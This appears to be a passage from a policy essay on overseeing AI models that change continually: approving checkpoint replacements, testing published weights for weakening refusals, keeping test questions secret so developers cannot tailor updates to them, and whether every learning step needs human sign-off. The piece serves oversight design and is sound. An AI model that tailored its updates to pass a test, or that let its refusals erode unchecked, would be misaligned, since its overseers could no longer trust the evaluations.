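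An organisation that runs its own model could at least be required to record the model's hash and approve any replacement, which would have covered the coding agent in Irregular's experiment. For private individuals, the law would mostly have to act after the harm. Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding people responsible if they deliberately modify a model to do something illegal, but notes that they may be hard to find or unable to pay.

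This makes the original decision to publish the weights more important, because it may be anyone's last chance to check the model. Before publishing, a developer could put copies through months of simulated ordinary use and measure how quickly their refusals weaken.

### Tests that the system learns from

Switching learning off during a test keeps a system from learning directly from the questions, but if a company keeps the updates that score well and discards the rest, it still selects for versions that do well on that test. Fresh questions would help, but 1,900 for each version would come to about 274,000 a month. An outside tester could instead keep a large secret collection of questions, draw from it at random and report only whether a version passed. The developer would then have less information to tailor its updates to the test, but it would also find out less about what went wrong.

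### Must every change still be promoted?

The best argument that stage-based limits can survive continuous change is that a change affects nobody until a server loads the new checkpoint, attaches the adapter or adds the note to the model's context. The software that does this can also record the step, delay it or require a person's signature. Companies choose the pace of updates for commercial reasons. If a law required it, Cursor could deploy a new Composer checkpoint only once a week, and the model would still improve, though more slowly. With a drift bound, people would need to step in only when the accumulated change was large enough to matter.

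The best argument against this kind of limit is that some systems change as they are being used. A model that updates its weights as it reads a report may take 128 steps before it answers, and the person who supplied the report gets the answer straight away. If each step counted as a promotion, only a program could approve so many, and a person would no longer make the decision. Approval of a system that keeps learning is also a weaker guide to what people will be using next month. And if slower promotion means slower learning, developers who accept the limit may fall behind those who don't.

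The first argument is more convincing for a central model such as Composer, which has one current version and is controlled by one company. The second is stronger for personal memories, updates within a single task and copies on private computers. But many systems could be built either way. For example, an office assistant could use a note about one employee's preferences immediately, but hold any note meant for the whole company until someone has read it.
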